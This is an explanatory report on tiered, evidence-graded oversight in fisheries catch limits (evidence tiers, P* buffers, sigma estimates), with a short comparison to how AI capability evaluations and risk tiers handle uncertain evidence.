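# Tiered assurance: matching the strictness of oversight to the quality of the evidence, in fisheries and in AI evaluation

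## Oversight graded by evidence: the idea and its origins

Under tiered assurance, a regulator sorts the things it oversees by how much reliable information it has about each one, and leaves a wider safety margin where the information is worse. Fisheries managers have taken this approach furthest. Australia, the United States and the body that advises European governments on fishing all use such systems, and researchers have had time to check how well some of them work. Governments and companies that test AI models for dangerous abilities have a related problem, since some of their tests provide strong evidence and others very little. But their rules mostly grade models by how much harm the models could do.

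The Pacific Fishery Management Council sorts fish stocks by the quality of the evidence because it has to set catch limits even for those with little data. *Operationalising the risk-cost-catch trade-off* (Dichmont, Fulton and colleagues, 2017) lists two examples from the west coast of the United States in its review of tier systems. For canary rockfish, scientists have age and size samples, a trend in abundance from research surveys, and a population model that combines them. For Pacific grenadier, a deep-water species, they have reliable figures only for recent catches.

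The council can start from an estimate of how many rockfish there are, but it has no such estimate for the grenadier. Instead, it takes the average grenadier catch from a period when experts judge the stock to have been stable, uses that as a rough estimate of the limit, and cuts it by much more than it cuts the rockfish figure. Under the defaults that Dichmont and colleagues describe, the cut is about 4% for a stock with a good assessment and about 31% for a stock in the most data-poor class. The grenadier gets the larger cut because the council knows less about it, even though it may be in no worse shape than the rockfish. Closing the fishery until somebody pays for a survey would put boats out of work over a stock that may be perfectly healthy, while leaving catches where they are would mean assuming the stock is healthy because nobody has found a problem.

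### The vocabulary of catch limits

A stock assessment uses catch, survey and biological data to estimate how many fish a population holds and how heavily people fish it. In the US, the assessment yields an overfishing limit (OFL), the estimated catch above which overfishing begins. Managers subtract a buffer from the OFL to allow for error in the estimate, which leaves the acceptable biological catch (ABC). With an OFL of 1,000 tonnes and a buffer of 31%, the ABC is 690 tonnes.

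The federal definition, reproduced in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019), ties the ABC to scientific uncertainty and to the council's risk policy. Scientists should judge how uncertain an estimate is, while the choice of how much risk to run belongs to whoever answers to the public. Dichmont and colleagues think that managers would find it easier to justify their buffers if they kept the two apart. The annual catch limit that boats face may be lower than the ABC, for social, economic or other reasons, but not higher.

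Overfishing means that people are removing fish too fast. The limit reference point is the population size below which a stock should not fall, often 20% of its unfished size. Under Australian federal policy, managers should keep stocks above that point at least 90% of the time and must not allow targeted fishing of a stock at or below it.

Nobody observes the true population, so nobody knows for certain which side of the limit a stock is on. Dichmont and colleagues calculated how often an assessment would place a stock on the correct side of a 20% limit. A precise assessment almost always flagged a stock that had dropped below the limit. As precision fell, it missed more of these stocks, and the chance of a false alarm for a healthy stock rose towards one half.

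That analysis assumes an unbiased assessment, meaning one whose errors don't lean consistently one way. Suppose the true limit for a stock is 1,000 tonnes. A method that returns 700 one year and 1,300 the next, but is right on average, has high variance because its estimates scatter around the truth. A large enough buffer will keep the permitted catch under the true limit in most years. If a method is biased and returns about 1,300 every year, its results look reassuringly steady, but a 15% buffer still lets boats take about 1,105 tonnes each year.

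Fisheries data can be misleading in several ways. *Precautionary approach to capture fisheries* (1995), a set of guidelines from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), includes two in its list of hypotheses for assessors to consider: fishers may systematically under-report their catch, and abundance estimates based on the fleet's own data may not track the real population. Boats go where the fish are, so their catch rates can stay high while the stock shrinks. In simulations, Dichmont and colleagues found that risk to the stock generally rose as data became scarcer, which they attributed to biased assessments and slow responses to unexpected declines.

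### Evidence tiers and risk tiers

Evidence tiers classify a system by how reliable the available information about it is, while risk tiers classify it by how much harm it could do, regardless of the quality of the evidence. AI policy has many schemes based on risk tiers and few based on evidence tiers. The two are easy to confuse because both sort systems into a few ordered categories, with stricter rules at one end.

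*Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), part of a report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, endorsed tiers that match obligations to an AI system's risks and capabilities. It noted general support for the idea among the companies and researchers who commented. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers by expected harm and has developers set the safeguards for each tier in advance. In its example, society might accept a system with a 1% chance of causing serious harm and refuse one with a 5% chance.

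To decide which risk tier a model belongs in, developers have mostly used capability evaluations, which give the model specific tasks and score its performance. Some tasks bear directly on a danger. For example, an evaluation might measure how much more a model helps people make dangerous biological agents than an internet search would. Other tasks, such as mathematics problems, measure general ability that might carry over to dangerous fields. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

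The score also depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Caputo and colleagues consider it a drawback that capability evaluations give only lower bounds. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it. Someone may do so after release, using better tools with the same model. In fisheries terms, this error is a bias, because it tends to make the model look less capable than it is.

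So the harm a model could do and the quality of the evidence about that harm can vary independently, as harm and evidence can in fisheries. The examples below are invented.

| | Low potential harm | High potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | Fishing for a fast-breeding species that scientists survey every year; a translation model that outsiders have tested for years | Fishing for a slow-breeding species that scientists survey every year; a model that experts have tested hard and found able to plan a serious cyberattack |
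| Poor evidence | Fishing for a fast-breeding species with catch records only; a new translation model that nobody outside the company has tested | Fishing for a slow-breeding species with catch records only; a new general-purpose model that failed a few quick tests of weapons knowledge |

The model at the bottom right is a problem for a scheme that has only risk tiers. It failed its tests, so it may well go into a low tier, alongside models that people have examined for years. Further testing may be the most useful thing anyone can do about this barely tested model, but it would change little for the well-tested dangerous one, where the regulator should be asking about safeguards.

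Fisheries managers have tried to grade oversight by both evidence and risk at once. The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) includes a draft rule for the US Caribbean that sorts stocks with no accepted assessment into two tiers. The tiers depend on how vulnerable a stock is to fishing, judged by how well it can recover and how exposed it is to the fleet. For a less vulnerable stock, managers could start from almost three times the 75th percentile of past annual landings. For a more vulnerable one, they could start from at most just under twice the average. Both figures were then reduced by roughly a tenth or more for scientific uncertainty. If fewer than two-thirds of the participating scientists agreed that a stock belonged in the lenient tier, it went into the strict one, so doubt about the risk also led to a stricter limit. The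 Caribbean council had not approved the draft when the inventory came out.

Caputo and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They want risk tiers to include safety buffers that shrink as measurement error shrinks. Higher tiers would have larger buffers and a heavier burden of proof for anyone who wants to reduce them. The strictness of oversight would therefore depend on the quality of the evidence as well as the level of risk. Caputo and colleagues don't give a formula for the size of the buffer, the problem on which fisheries scientists have spent the most effort.

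### From a principle to a graded rule

The legal idea behind these systems began with a narrower one. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The principle does not specify how strict those measures should be, or distinguish between a little uncertainty and a lot.

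In June 1995 the Swedish government and the FAO brought experts to Lysekil, Sweden, to work out what precaution should mean for fishing. Much of the earlier argument had been about who must supply the evidence (the burden of proof) and the criteria for judging it (the standard of proof). Precaution had often meant reversing the burden, so that an activity counted as harmful until someone showed otherwise.

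The Lysekil guidelines state that all fishing affects the environment, so managers should not presume the effects to be negligible. They require prior review and authorisation, a management plan, and interim restrictions until the plan exists, but they do not require fishing to stop until scientists have assessed every effect and found it harmless. The standard of proof should be proportionate to the potential risk and take some account of the expected benefits, an approach this report calls grading by risk.

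The same FAO guidelines also match caution to the quality of the evidence. Where managers have enough information to quantify the uncertainty in their data, they can include it explicitly in the calculation; where they don't, the guidelines advise them to allow for the unknown uncertainty by being more conservative. Managers should also be cautious when their data system has little power to detect a bad trend, since finding no decline is then only weak evidence that there isn't one.

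Two months later, on 4 August 1995, states adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995). It covers stocks that straddle national waters and the high seas, and species that migrate long distances. Under Article 6, states "shall be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate". This makes caution a matter of degree, which the Rio Declaration did not, and the duty binds the states that join. The agreement has been in force since 11 December 2001 (United Nations, 2024).

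The agreement also covers fisheries with hardly any information. For a new fishery, states must adopt cautious limits early and keep them until they have enough data to assess the effect of fishing on the stock, after which the fishery may grow gradually. Where the information needed for a reference point is poor or absent, states must set a provisional one, which they may base on a similar and better-known stock, and increase monitoring so that they can revise it. The agreement does not specify how much more cautious states must be when information is poor.

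National and regional bodies were left to quantify the idea. Dichmont and colleagues found only three jurisdictions in the world that had formally developed and adopted tiers for this purpose.

Australia's scheme dates from 2005, when scientists set out four tiers for the Southern and Eastern Scalefish and Shark Fishery. A federal harvest policy followed in 2007. Of the systems in the review, only Australia's explicitly aims for risk equivalency, meaning that every tier should carry the same probability of a bad outcome, however poor its data. According to the review, managers have not fully put this aim into practice.

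In the United States the push came from Congress, which amended the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fishing law, in 2006. *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions*, from the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), gives better use of science in decisions as one purpose of the amendments. Under a proposed rule from NMFS, annual catch limits were due by 2010 for fisheries undergoing overfishing and by 2011 for all others, with some statutory exceptions. The agency's final rule, *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Annual Catch Limits; National Standard Guidelines*, explained how to comply and how the various limits relate to one another. Regional councils now needed limits even for stocks that nobody had assessed, so they sorted stocks into tiers by the data available and set larger buffers for the data-poor ones. By 2019 only New England's council had rules without tiers, though the Caribbean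 council's rules were still in draft. The federal guidelines were still in effect in August 2026, according to *National Standards* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

Europe adopted tiers last, and for a different reason. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body, advises the European Union on how much fish to catch. For many stocks, it lacked the data for a full assessment and gave no numerical advice. In 2012 it introduced six categories so that it could give such advice, with methods suited to the data in each category and more precaution where data were scarcer. The number of data-limited stocks with numerical advice rose sixfold.

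### The four working parts

These regimes differ, but they all use a sorting rule and a buffer. The sorting rule assigns each stock to an evidence tier. Dichmont and colleagues advise basing it on what an assessment can estimate as well as on what data are available, because two stocks with similar data can support assessments of very different quality. The buffer is the gap between the estimated limit and the permitted catch, and it is bigger for tiers with weaker evidence.

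Neither part shows that the combination works. The FAO guidelines therefore say that managers should not accept a plan until somebody has tested it as a whole and shown that it avoids the outcomes it is meant to avoid. Fisheries scientists do this with management strategy evaluation. They run the entire procedure, from data collection to catch limit, on simulated populations whose true state they know, and count how often it fails.

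The remaining part is a rule for renewing the evidence. An early version appears in the Fish Stocks Agreement, which requires extra monitoring wherever a reference point is provisional. The FAO guidelines add a periodic review of the level of precaution itself. Some regimes explicitly aim to move stocks up to better-informed tiers. Under Australia's, a stock need not move up if the fishery's value doesn't justify the cost of the data, provided that the risk stays the same. This is cheaper for small fisheries, but it makes setting the right buffer more important, since less new data will come in to correct a wrong one.

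## How fish stocks are sorted into evidence tiers

Regulators can sort stocks by the data they have on each one or by what an assessment can reliably estimate from those data, and most working systems do some of both. Sorting by data is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a survey exists. But plentiful data can still produce a bad estimate, and since a buffer is meant to cover error in the estimate, sorting by reliability suits that purpose better.

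School whiting, a fish caught off south-eastern Australia, is a useful example of how tier systems sort stocks. Dichmont and colleagues worked out which tiers the whiting and other Australian stocks would fall into under the rules that three other fisheries used in about 2014.

### One stock under four systems

The whiting belongs to Australia's Southern and Eastern Scalefish and Shark Fishery (SESSF), which has four tiers. Tier 1 is for stocks with a quantitative assessment that estimates biomass (the total weight of fish) and fishing mortality (the rate at which fishing kills them). Tier 2 is for stocks with similar but less robust assessments, and it was empty at the time of the review. Tier 3 stocks have no such assessment, but scientists know the ages or lengths of the fish that boats bring in. Heavily fished stocks have few old fish, so scientists can estimate the fishing rate from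 the age pattern. For tier 4 stocks, scientists use catch per unit of effort, such as the catch from a day's fishing, as a stand-in for abundance. In 2010 the fishery had 12 stocks in tier 1, four in tier 3 and 14 in tier 4.

The Australian rules put school whiting in tier 1 because it had the right kind of assessment, and gave less weight to how reliable that assessment was.

The US west coast groundfish fishery covers more than 90 species, including rockfish, sharks and skates. Its stocks were sorted into three categories, from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Category 1 stocks had a model that follows the age or size groups in the population, and enough data to tell a good breeding year from a poor one. Category 2 stocks mostly had simpler models fitted to past catches and some measure of abundance. Category 3 stocks had little data beyond catch records, and some lacked even reliable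 catch records. Of the 144 stocks with an overfishing limit in 2014, 21 were in category 1, 29 in category 2 and 94 (about two-thirds) in category 3.

Dichmont and colleagues judged that school whiting would probably fall into category 2 on the west coast, because its assessment results were sensitive to the model's assumptions. It would be placed in sub-category 2d, for full assessments much less certain than those in category 1. With the same data and model, the stock would take a cut of about 17% there, compared with none in Australia.

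Alaska's system sorts its 10 federally managed crab stocks into five tiers, mainly by what scientists can estimate. A stock is in tier 1 if they can reliably estimate its biomass, the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch, and the fishing rate that would produce that catch, with a probability distribution for the rate. Tier 2 requires the same estimates but not the distribution. In tier 3, scientists can reliably estimate the biomass but not the relationship between the number of spawners and the number of young, so they use proxies for the other two quantities. In tier 4, they lack the biological data for the usual proxy for the fishing rate, and in tier 5 they have only a catch history.

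In 2014, the North Pacific council had no crab stocks in tier 1 or 2, three in tier 3, four in tier 4 and three in tier 5. It had defined the top tiers by the quality of evidence they required, and it left them empty when no stock qualified. School whiting would go into tier 3.

The golden king crab of the Aleutian Islands was a tier 5 stock in 2014. NOAA Fisheries (2025), also known as NMFS, lists assessments of the crab's eastern and western stocks completed between April and June 2025. Under the 2014 rules, a new assessment would move a stock out of tier 5 only if it gave a reliable estimate of biomass.

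ICES, the body that advises European governments, used a decision tree to place stocks in six categories. Category 1 stocks had a full assessment and a forecast. Category 2 stocks had both, but scientists trusted them only for the general direction of change. Category 3 stocks had a reliable index of abundance or something similar, and category 4 stocks had catch data good enough to approximate a sustainable yield. Category 5 stocks had only records of landings, and category 6 was for stocks with negligible landings or minor bycatch. Cod were in category 1 in the North Sea but in category 6 around Rockall, in the Atlantic. School whiting would be in category 1 under this system.

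The table below gives the placements for the whiting and for two Australian stocks with weaker evidence.

| System, as of about 2014 | School whiting | Redfish | Blue warehou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (SESSF) | Tier 1 of 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
| US west coast groundfish | Category 2 of 3 | Category 3 | Category 3 |
| Alaskan crab | Tier 3 of 5 | Tier 5 | Tier 5 |
| ICES | Category 1 of 6 | Category 4 | Category 3 |

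Dichmont and colleagues found that the tier systems broadly agreed, and most of Australia's tier 1 stocks were also in high tiers elsewhere. But Australia and ICES rank redfish and blue warehou in opposite orders. Australia ranked data on the ages of caught fish above the trend in catch rates, an order that simulations have not supported, while ICES would have ranked the stock with the catch-rate trend higher.

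### Having data and being able to estimate

The Mid-Atlantic council, on the US east coast, is the clearest case of sorting by reliability. The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's 2019 inventory describes the Mid-Atlantic council's four levels. At each level, the Mid-Atlantic council's scientific committee decides how much of an assessment it can accept.

| Level | Overfishing limit | Uncertainty around the limit |
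|---|---|---|
| 1 | The committee accepts the assessment's figure | The committee accepts the assessment's own probability distribution |
| 2 | The committee accepts the assessment's figure | The assessment team adjusts the distribution, and the committee accepts the change |
| 3 | The committee accepts the assessment's figure | The committee works out the uncertainty itself, partly from studies that pool other assessments |
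| 4 | The committee finds that nobody can specify one | None |

To reach level 1, an assessment must capture all the important sources of uncertainty and reflect the relevant biology of the stock. No level depends on a particular kind of data, so a stock with decades of surveys could be placed at level 3 if the committee thought its model understated the error.

The assessment must also be free of substantial retrospective patterns. These appear when estimates for earlier years keep shifting in the same direction as scientists add new data. If each new assessment lowers the previous one's estimates for past years, the method has probably been overestimating the stock. Checking for these patterns is one of the few ways to detect bias without knowing the true population.

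Dichmont, Punt and colleagues (2015), in *Is risk consistent across tier-based harvest control rule management systems?*, call it best practice to define tiers by what assessments can estimate as well as by the data available. Managers want to control the chance of overfishing, which depends on how far the estimated limit is from the true one. The available data are only an indirect guide to the size of that error. A regulator that sorts stocks by data alone bases its buffers on the untested assumption that more data mean less error.

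The difference is sharpest for stocks with only catch records. On the west coast, scientists can estimate an overfishing limit for these stocks by running a model on past catches. But they first have to assume how depleted the stock is relative to its unfished size, so managers can't use the result to determine whether the stock is depleted.

A model's own error bars aren't enough to decide a stock's tier either. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process for 2027-2028* (draft, September 2026) warns that assessments in categories 2 and 3 tend to underestimate their uncertainty. When data are limited, scientists fix some quantities in advance, such as the natural death rate, instead of estimating them. The model's error bars leave out the uncertainty in those fixed values, so its results look more precise than they are.

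The draft would also replace the west coast's old sub-categories with six levels, from 1a to 2c, plus a single category 3. Scientists would rate each category 1 or 2 assessment separately on its data and on its model's performance. At level 1a, for example, the data should include an informative survey and reliable catch records, and the model should fit them well, with little sign of retrospective bias. At level 1c, the survey may cover only part of the stock's range, and the model's main quantities may be hard to estimate.

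Under the draft, a stock's category would depend on more than the types of data available. A model that uses catches, lengths and surveys could qualify for category 1. But in simulations, the results were substantially uncertain when a stock had fewer than ten years of length data, and an assessment with that little data could end up in category 3.

The levels are meant to form a continuum. Levels 1c and 2a have the same sigma, which represents scientific uncertainty in the estimate, so a weak category 1 assessment is treated the same as a strong category 2 assessment. Otherwise, two assessments of nearly equal quality could lead to quite different catch limits because they fall on either side of a boundary, which would give everyone involved a reason to argue about the boundary.

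The levels have a third column for signs from the wider ecosystem that the assessment leaves out. The *2025 West Coast Groundfish Stock Assessment at a Glance* (2025), from two federal research centres, NWFSC and SWFSC, piloted the idea by rating conditions as favourable, neutral or unfavourable. Under the draft, strong evidence that a stock is becoming less productive would count towards a worse level. There is a case for this, since a model that misses bad conditions may overestimate the stock. But a stock's level would then partly reflect how much trouble the stock is in, rather than only how well its condition is known.

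### Testing Australia's tiers against its data

Dichmont and colleagues tested how closely data and tiers match in Australia. They used an expanded set of eight tiers, numbered 0 to 7. Natalie Dowling, a member of the team, had drawn up the set with others in 2013 to describe all the harvest strategies in Australian federal fisheries. Experts on each fishery scored seven types of data from 0 (the best data) to 3 (no data): independent surveys, catch per unit of effort, the lengths of caught fish, their ages, total catch including discards, landed catch, and fishing effort.

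The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores on which the stocks differ most. On a chart of those combinations, stocks with similar data appear close together. If the tiers reflected the data, each tier would form its own cluster.

The best-informed stocks, in tiers 0 and 1, were well separated from those in tier 7 and, to some extent, from those in tier 6. The tiers in between overlapped heavily.

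A checklist of available data would not have been enough to sort the prawns in Australia's northern fishery into tiers. Blue endeavour prawns had the same scores as brown and grooved tiger prawns, but the tiger prawns were in tier 0 and the endeavour prawns in tier 2. The effort records for endeavour prawns were good, but boats weren't targeting them, so the records were less useful for estimating how many there were. Common banana prawns were in tier 4 despite having independent surveys and high-quality catch and effort data. Their numbers depend strongly on environmental conditions that scientists don't understand well, which rules out a more formal assessment.

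The tiers are harder to separate statistically because 19 of the 52 stocks and species groups were in tier 4 and several other tiers had five or fewer. The scores were also coarse. The experts repeated the exercise some months later with similar results, but this shows only that they were consistent. The prawn cases don't depend on the statistics and are stronger evidence that a stock's tier may not match its data.

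### Who decides, and what happens when they disagree

In the United States and at ICES, scientists assign stocks to tiers. In Australia, fishing industry representatives and managers take part too. Some Australian stocks have catch rates as well as age or length data, and for these the group uses its judgement to choose between tier 3 and tier 4. Tier 4 carries the larger cut, so some of the people making the choice have a stake in it.

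On the west coast, a review panel recommends a category and the council's scientific committee assigns it. The 2026 draft states that no assessment will fit wholly into one level. Scientists are to judge where most of the evidence points, give more weight to whatever most affects the catch limit, and document their reasoning.

Dichmont and colleagues reviewed four systems, all of which rely on expert judgement somewhere. They think this judgement may help to even out the risk between tiers. But the main drawback of sorting by reliability is that such judgement makes the sorting subjective and hard to test, because a committee's decisions are difficult to program into a simulation.

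The west coast rules of 2014 let scientists demote a stock with plenty of data from category 1 to category 2 if its full assessment was out of date, didn't estimate how breeding success varied from year to year, or gave different answers under plausible changes to its assumptions. Such cases went into sub-category 2d, which included shortbelly rockfish. The 2026 draft covers problems that arise earlier in an assessment. If the data turn out to be too thin for category 1, the team should consider a simpler method suited to category 2 or 3, and the review panel can recommend the result or reject it.

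Pacific sardine, which the same council manages separately from groundfish, is a recent example of stricter treatment. Scientists had no new assessment for the 2026–27 season, so they kept the previous year's overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes. They then applied the uncertainty figure for category 3, citing the lack of new information and the fish's short generation time (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026). The last assessment was only a year old, but a sardine population can change a lot in a year, which a fixed expiry date for all stocks would not account for.

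The Gulf of Mexico council must re-evaluate the placement of any stock below the top tier if the trend in the stock's landings changes in three consecutive years.

Councils can also push back against their scientists. At its November 2025 meeting, the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) asked staff and NMFS to explore, with its scientific committee, how much discretion there was to recommend alternative ABCs. After the meeting, the committee had to review additional analyses of that year's widow rockfish assessment, according to a meeting notice in the Federal Register (2025).

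Under the draft rule for the US Caribbean, a stock enters the more lenient tier only if two-thirds of the scientists taking part support it. With 12 scientists voting, eight would have to favour leniency, so five could block it. If the scientists can't agree, the stock stays out of the lenient tier, which disadvantages the fishing fleet. That gives the fleet a reason to support better data, but it also gives a cautious minority a lot of power.

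### New England's alternative

The New England Fishery Management Council uses a risk policy assessment, which it adopted in June 2016, instead of tiers to judge uncertainty and risk. Its *2025 Risk Policy Matrix for the Groundfish FMP* (2025) sets out several factors for each stock, including biomass, the type and uncertainty of the assessment, vulnerability to climate change, the condition of the fish and the number of young fish joining the stock. One entry records a retrospective pattern, in which earlier assessments had projected more spawning fish than the 2025 assessment estimated for the same years.

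Using the matrix avoids sudden jumps between tiers and lets scientists account for problems that the tier definitions didn't anticipate. But outsiders will find it harder to predict the catch limit from the facts. The matrix also combines the state of the stock with the quality of the evidence. Unless the council separates the two when it sets a limit, a fleet won't know whether a lower limit reflects a shrinking stock or a poor assessment, and more research could fix only a poor assessment.

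Scientists in New England still use a formula for the ABC. For the 2026–2030 limits, the New England Fishery Management Council (2025) told them to follow its groundfish control rule and consider the risk policy. The council was revising both, and its November plan (New England Fishery Management Council, 2025) included contract work on how to fit them together.

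## How the buffer is calculated

Once a stock has a tier, managers on the US west coast calculate the size of the cut from two numbers. Sigma expresses how far the estimated limit is likely to be from the true one, and P* (pronounced "P-star") is the chance decision makers will accept of exceeding the true limit.

### The P* formula

Scientists treat the true overfishing limit as lognormal around their estimate, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. Errors are therefore proportional, so the true limit is as likely to be less than half the estimate as more than double it. Sigma is the standard deviation of the bell curve. With a sigma of 0.36, the true limit has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 70% and 143% of the estimate.

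The estimate sits in the middle of the curve, so a council that let boats catch all of it would have an even chance of allowing overfishing. To bring the chance down to P*, the council needs a catch so low that the true limit has only a P* chance of being lower still. On a standard bell curve, z is the point with a share P* of the area below it. It is −0.126 for a P* of 0.45 and −0.253 for a P* of 0.40. Multiplying z by sigma gives the distance from the estimate on the logarithmic scale, and taking the exponential turns that distance into a multiplier:

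ABC = OFL × exp(z × sigma)

At a P* of 0.5, z is zero, so there is no buffer. The table shows the 2014 west coast defaults applied to an estimated limit of 1,000 tonnes.

| Category | Sigma | P* | Multiplier | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best evidence) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.956 | 956 tonnes |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.833 | 833 tonnes |
| 3 (weakest evidence) | 1.44 | 0.40 | 0.694 | 694 tonnes |

A 45% chance of overfishing is less reckless than it may sound, because it is the chance of exceeding the limit in a single year. A stock becomes depleted when overfishing goes on for years, and a new assessment may correct the limit before then.

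A bigger weakness is that P* doesn't account for how far the permitted catch might exceed the true limit. Under the formula's assumptions, the category 1 stock in the table has about a 2% chance that its permitted catch is more than double the true limit, compared with about 23% for the category 3 stock, even though the category 3 stock has a lower P*. Even if the council chose the same P* for every stock, those with poor evidence would still be much more likely to have a permitted catch far above the true limit.

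### Where sigma comes from

The figure of 0.36 comes from Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*. They could not compare assessments with the true populations, so they compared successive assessments of the same stock. For Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied fish on the coast, they had 15 assessments from 18 years. Estimates of the 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

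For each stock and year, the researchers took the logarithm of every available biomass estimate and measured how far each logarithm was from that year's average. They used up to 20 years of estimates per stock and pooled the deviations for 17 well-studied stocks. The pooled deviations had a standard deviation of 0.358.

They could more easily have used the margin of error that each assessment reports for itself. That margin averaged 18%, about half the variation they found between assessments. The gap was especially wide for shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish. Its latest assessment reported an error of only 9%, one of the smallest in the set, yet its successive assessments disagreed more than those of any other stock. Much of the disagreement arose because new information about which sizes of fish the gear was catching led scientists to change an assumption in the model. An assessment's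 own margin of error is calculated as if such assumptions were correct.

Pooling gave the council a figure it could use for stocks that scientists had assessed once or not at all. It also hid large differences between stocks, whose individual values ranged from about 0.10 to 0.92. Some of that spread is due to chance, because several stocks had only two or three assessments. Ralston and colleagues found no support for giving rockfish, flatfish and other groups separate values.

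They called 0.36 a lower bound because it covers only error in the estimate of how many fish there are. An overfishing limit also depends on a forecast of the stock and on the fishing rate the stock can withstand, which the calculation treated as known.

Nobody had a comparable set of repeated assessments for categories 2 and 3, so the council's scientists doubled the category 1 figure for category 2 and quadrupled it for category 3. According to the inventory from the Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council, no formal analysis of assessments supports these multiples. Larger values are reasonable because worse data should mean more error, but the category 3 value of 1.44 is a rule of thumb, so the system's largest cuts have the least evidence behind their size.

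### The values now in force

Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits*, projected several assessments of the same stock forward and compared the resulting overfishing limits, which are the quantity managers use. This gave a sigma of 0.533, or 0.485 when they allowed for random variation in the number of young fish. Repeating the old method with newer assessments gave 0.389.

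The council's scientific committee preferred a version that projected only one year ahead, which gave a sigma of 0.439. The software limited that analysis to a subset of species whose assessments happened to agree fairly well, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019). Under the old method, sigma was 0.342 for the subset and 0.389 for all the species. The committee scaled 0.439 up by the same ratio to get 0.50.

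It then doubled and quadrupled the new figure, as before. The council adopted the values for use from 2021.

| Category | Old sigma | New sigma | Cut at P* 0.45, old and new | Cut at P* 0.40, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 4.4%, 6.1% | 8.7%, 11.9% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 8.7%, 11.8% | 16.7%, 22.4% |
| 3 | 1.44 | 2.00 | 16.6%, 22.2% | 30.6%, 39.8% |

These are minimum starting values. Scientists can use a larger sigma where an assessment is unusually uncertain, and for categories 1 and 2 the cut grows as the assessment ages.

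The category 3 value rose from 1.44 to 2.00 because scientists had a better estimate for category 1 and kept the category 3 value at the same multiple of it. The increase was not based on any new evidence about category 3 stocks.

The new values may not last long either. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Recent reports* list includes one from September 2025 on a "New Proposed Sigma Approach", and the draft assessment rules of September 2026 would replace the broad categories with finer levels.

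Scientists on the Atlantic coast began with a default coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 100%, which corresponds to a sigma of about 0.83. According to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *OFL CV Guidance Document* (2020), they took this default from studies that ran assessment models on simulated fish populations. At a P* of 0.40, that sigma gives a cut of 19%, compared with 9% for the west coast's original category 1 figure.

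Part of the gap comes from the choice of method. In a simulation, scientists can compare an estimate with the true value, so they also count errors that every real assessment of a stock might share. The Mid-Atlantic committee has since varied the figure by stock, from 60% to 150% according to a draft of the same *OFL CV Guidance Document*. The committee wrote the guidance because members and stakeholders questioned the reasons for the different values.

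### Who chooses P*

On the west coast, the scientific committee sets sigma and the council chooses P*, up to a maximum of 0.45. *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2025) notes that federal law gives the committee sole authority over the ABC. The council can therefore ask for more caution than the scientists recommend, but not less.

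Keeping the two numbers separate shows where a cut comes from. The 2014 defaults took 4% off a category 1 limit and 31% off a category 3 limit, partly because the category 3 data were worse and partly because the default P* was lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.45. With a P* of 0.45, the category 3 cut would have been about 17%. Nearly half of the 31% therefore came from a choice about risk, which a fleet could take up with the council, though it would have to dispute the rest with the scientists.

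Under current values, the draft 2027 limits in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) cut English sole from 4,072 to 3,168 tonnes (22.2%) and Pacific cod from 3,200 to 1,926 tonnes (39.8%). Both cuts match the category 3 schedule, with a P* of 0.45 for the sole and 0.40 for the cod. At a P* of 0.45, the cod's ABC would be about 2,490 tonnes. The council took final action on the 2027–28 limits in June 2026, according to its page on the *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28*.

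Other councils divide the work differently. The council for Alaska allows a P* of up to 0.49, and several others choose 0.40 or less. In some regions, scientists set the ABC without a recommendation on risk from the council.

In June 2025, staff of the west coast council and NMFS listed a higher cap, 0.499, among the options for giving the fleet more fish. For a newly assessed stock with a limit of 1,000 tonnes, moving from 0.45 to 0.499 would raise the ABC from 939 to 999 tonnes in category 1 and from 778 to 995 tonnes in category 3, so the stocks with the weakest evidence would get the largest increases. The scientific committee would first have to confirm that the change didn't call for different sigmas. If the committee raised sigma to compensate, sigma, which is supposed to describe the evidence, would also reflect the scientists' view of acceptable risk.

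Smaller buffers might not increase catches. In 2024, boats caught less than a quarter of the annual limit for 19 of the 42 stocks and groups of stocks, and none of the 42 reached 90%. For many species, the buffer therefore does little to reduce catches directly. But boats catch several species together, so a low limit on one can keep a fleet away from the others.

### Fixed cuts

Some managers multiply the catch by a fixed number instead of using sigma. In Australia's south-eastern fishery, managers multiply the recommended catch by 0.95 for tier 3 stocks and by 0.85 for tier 4 stocks, and make no cut for tier 1. A recommended catch of 1,000 tonnes becomes 950 tonnes in tier 3 and 850 tonnes in tier 4.

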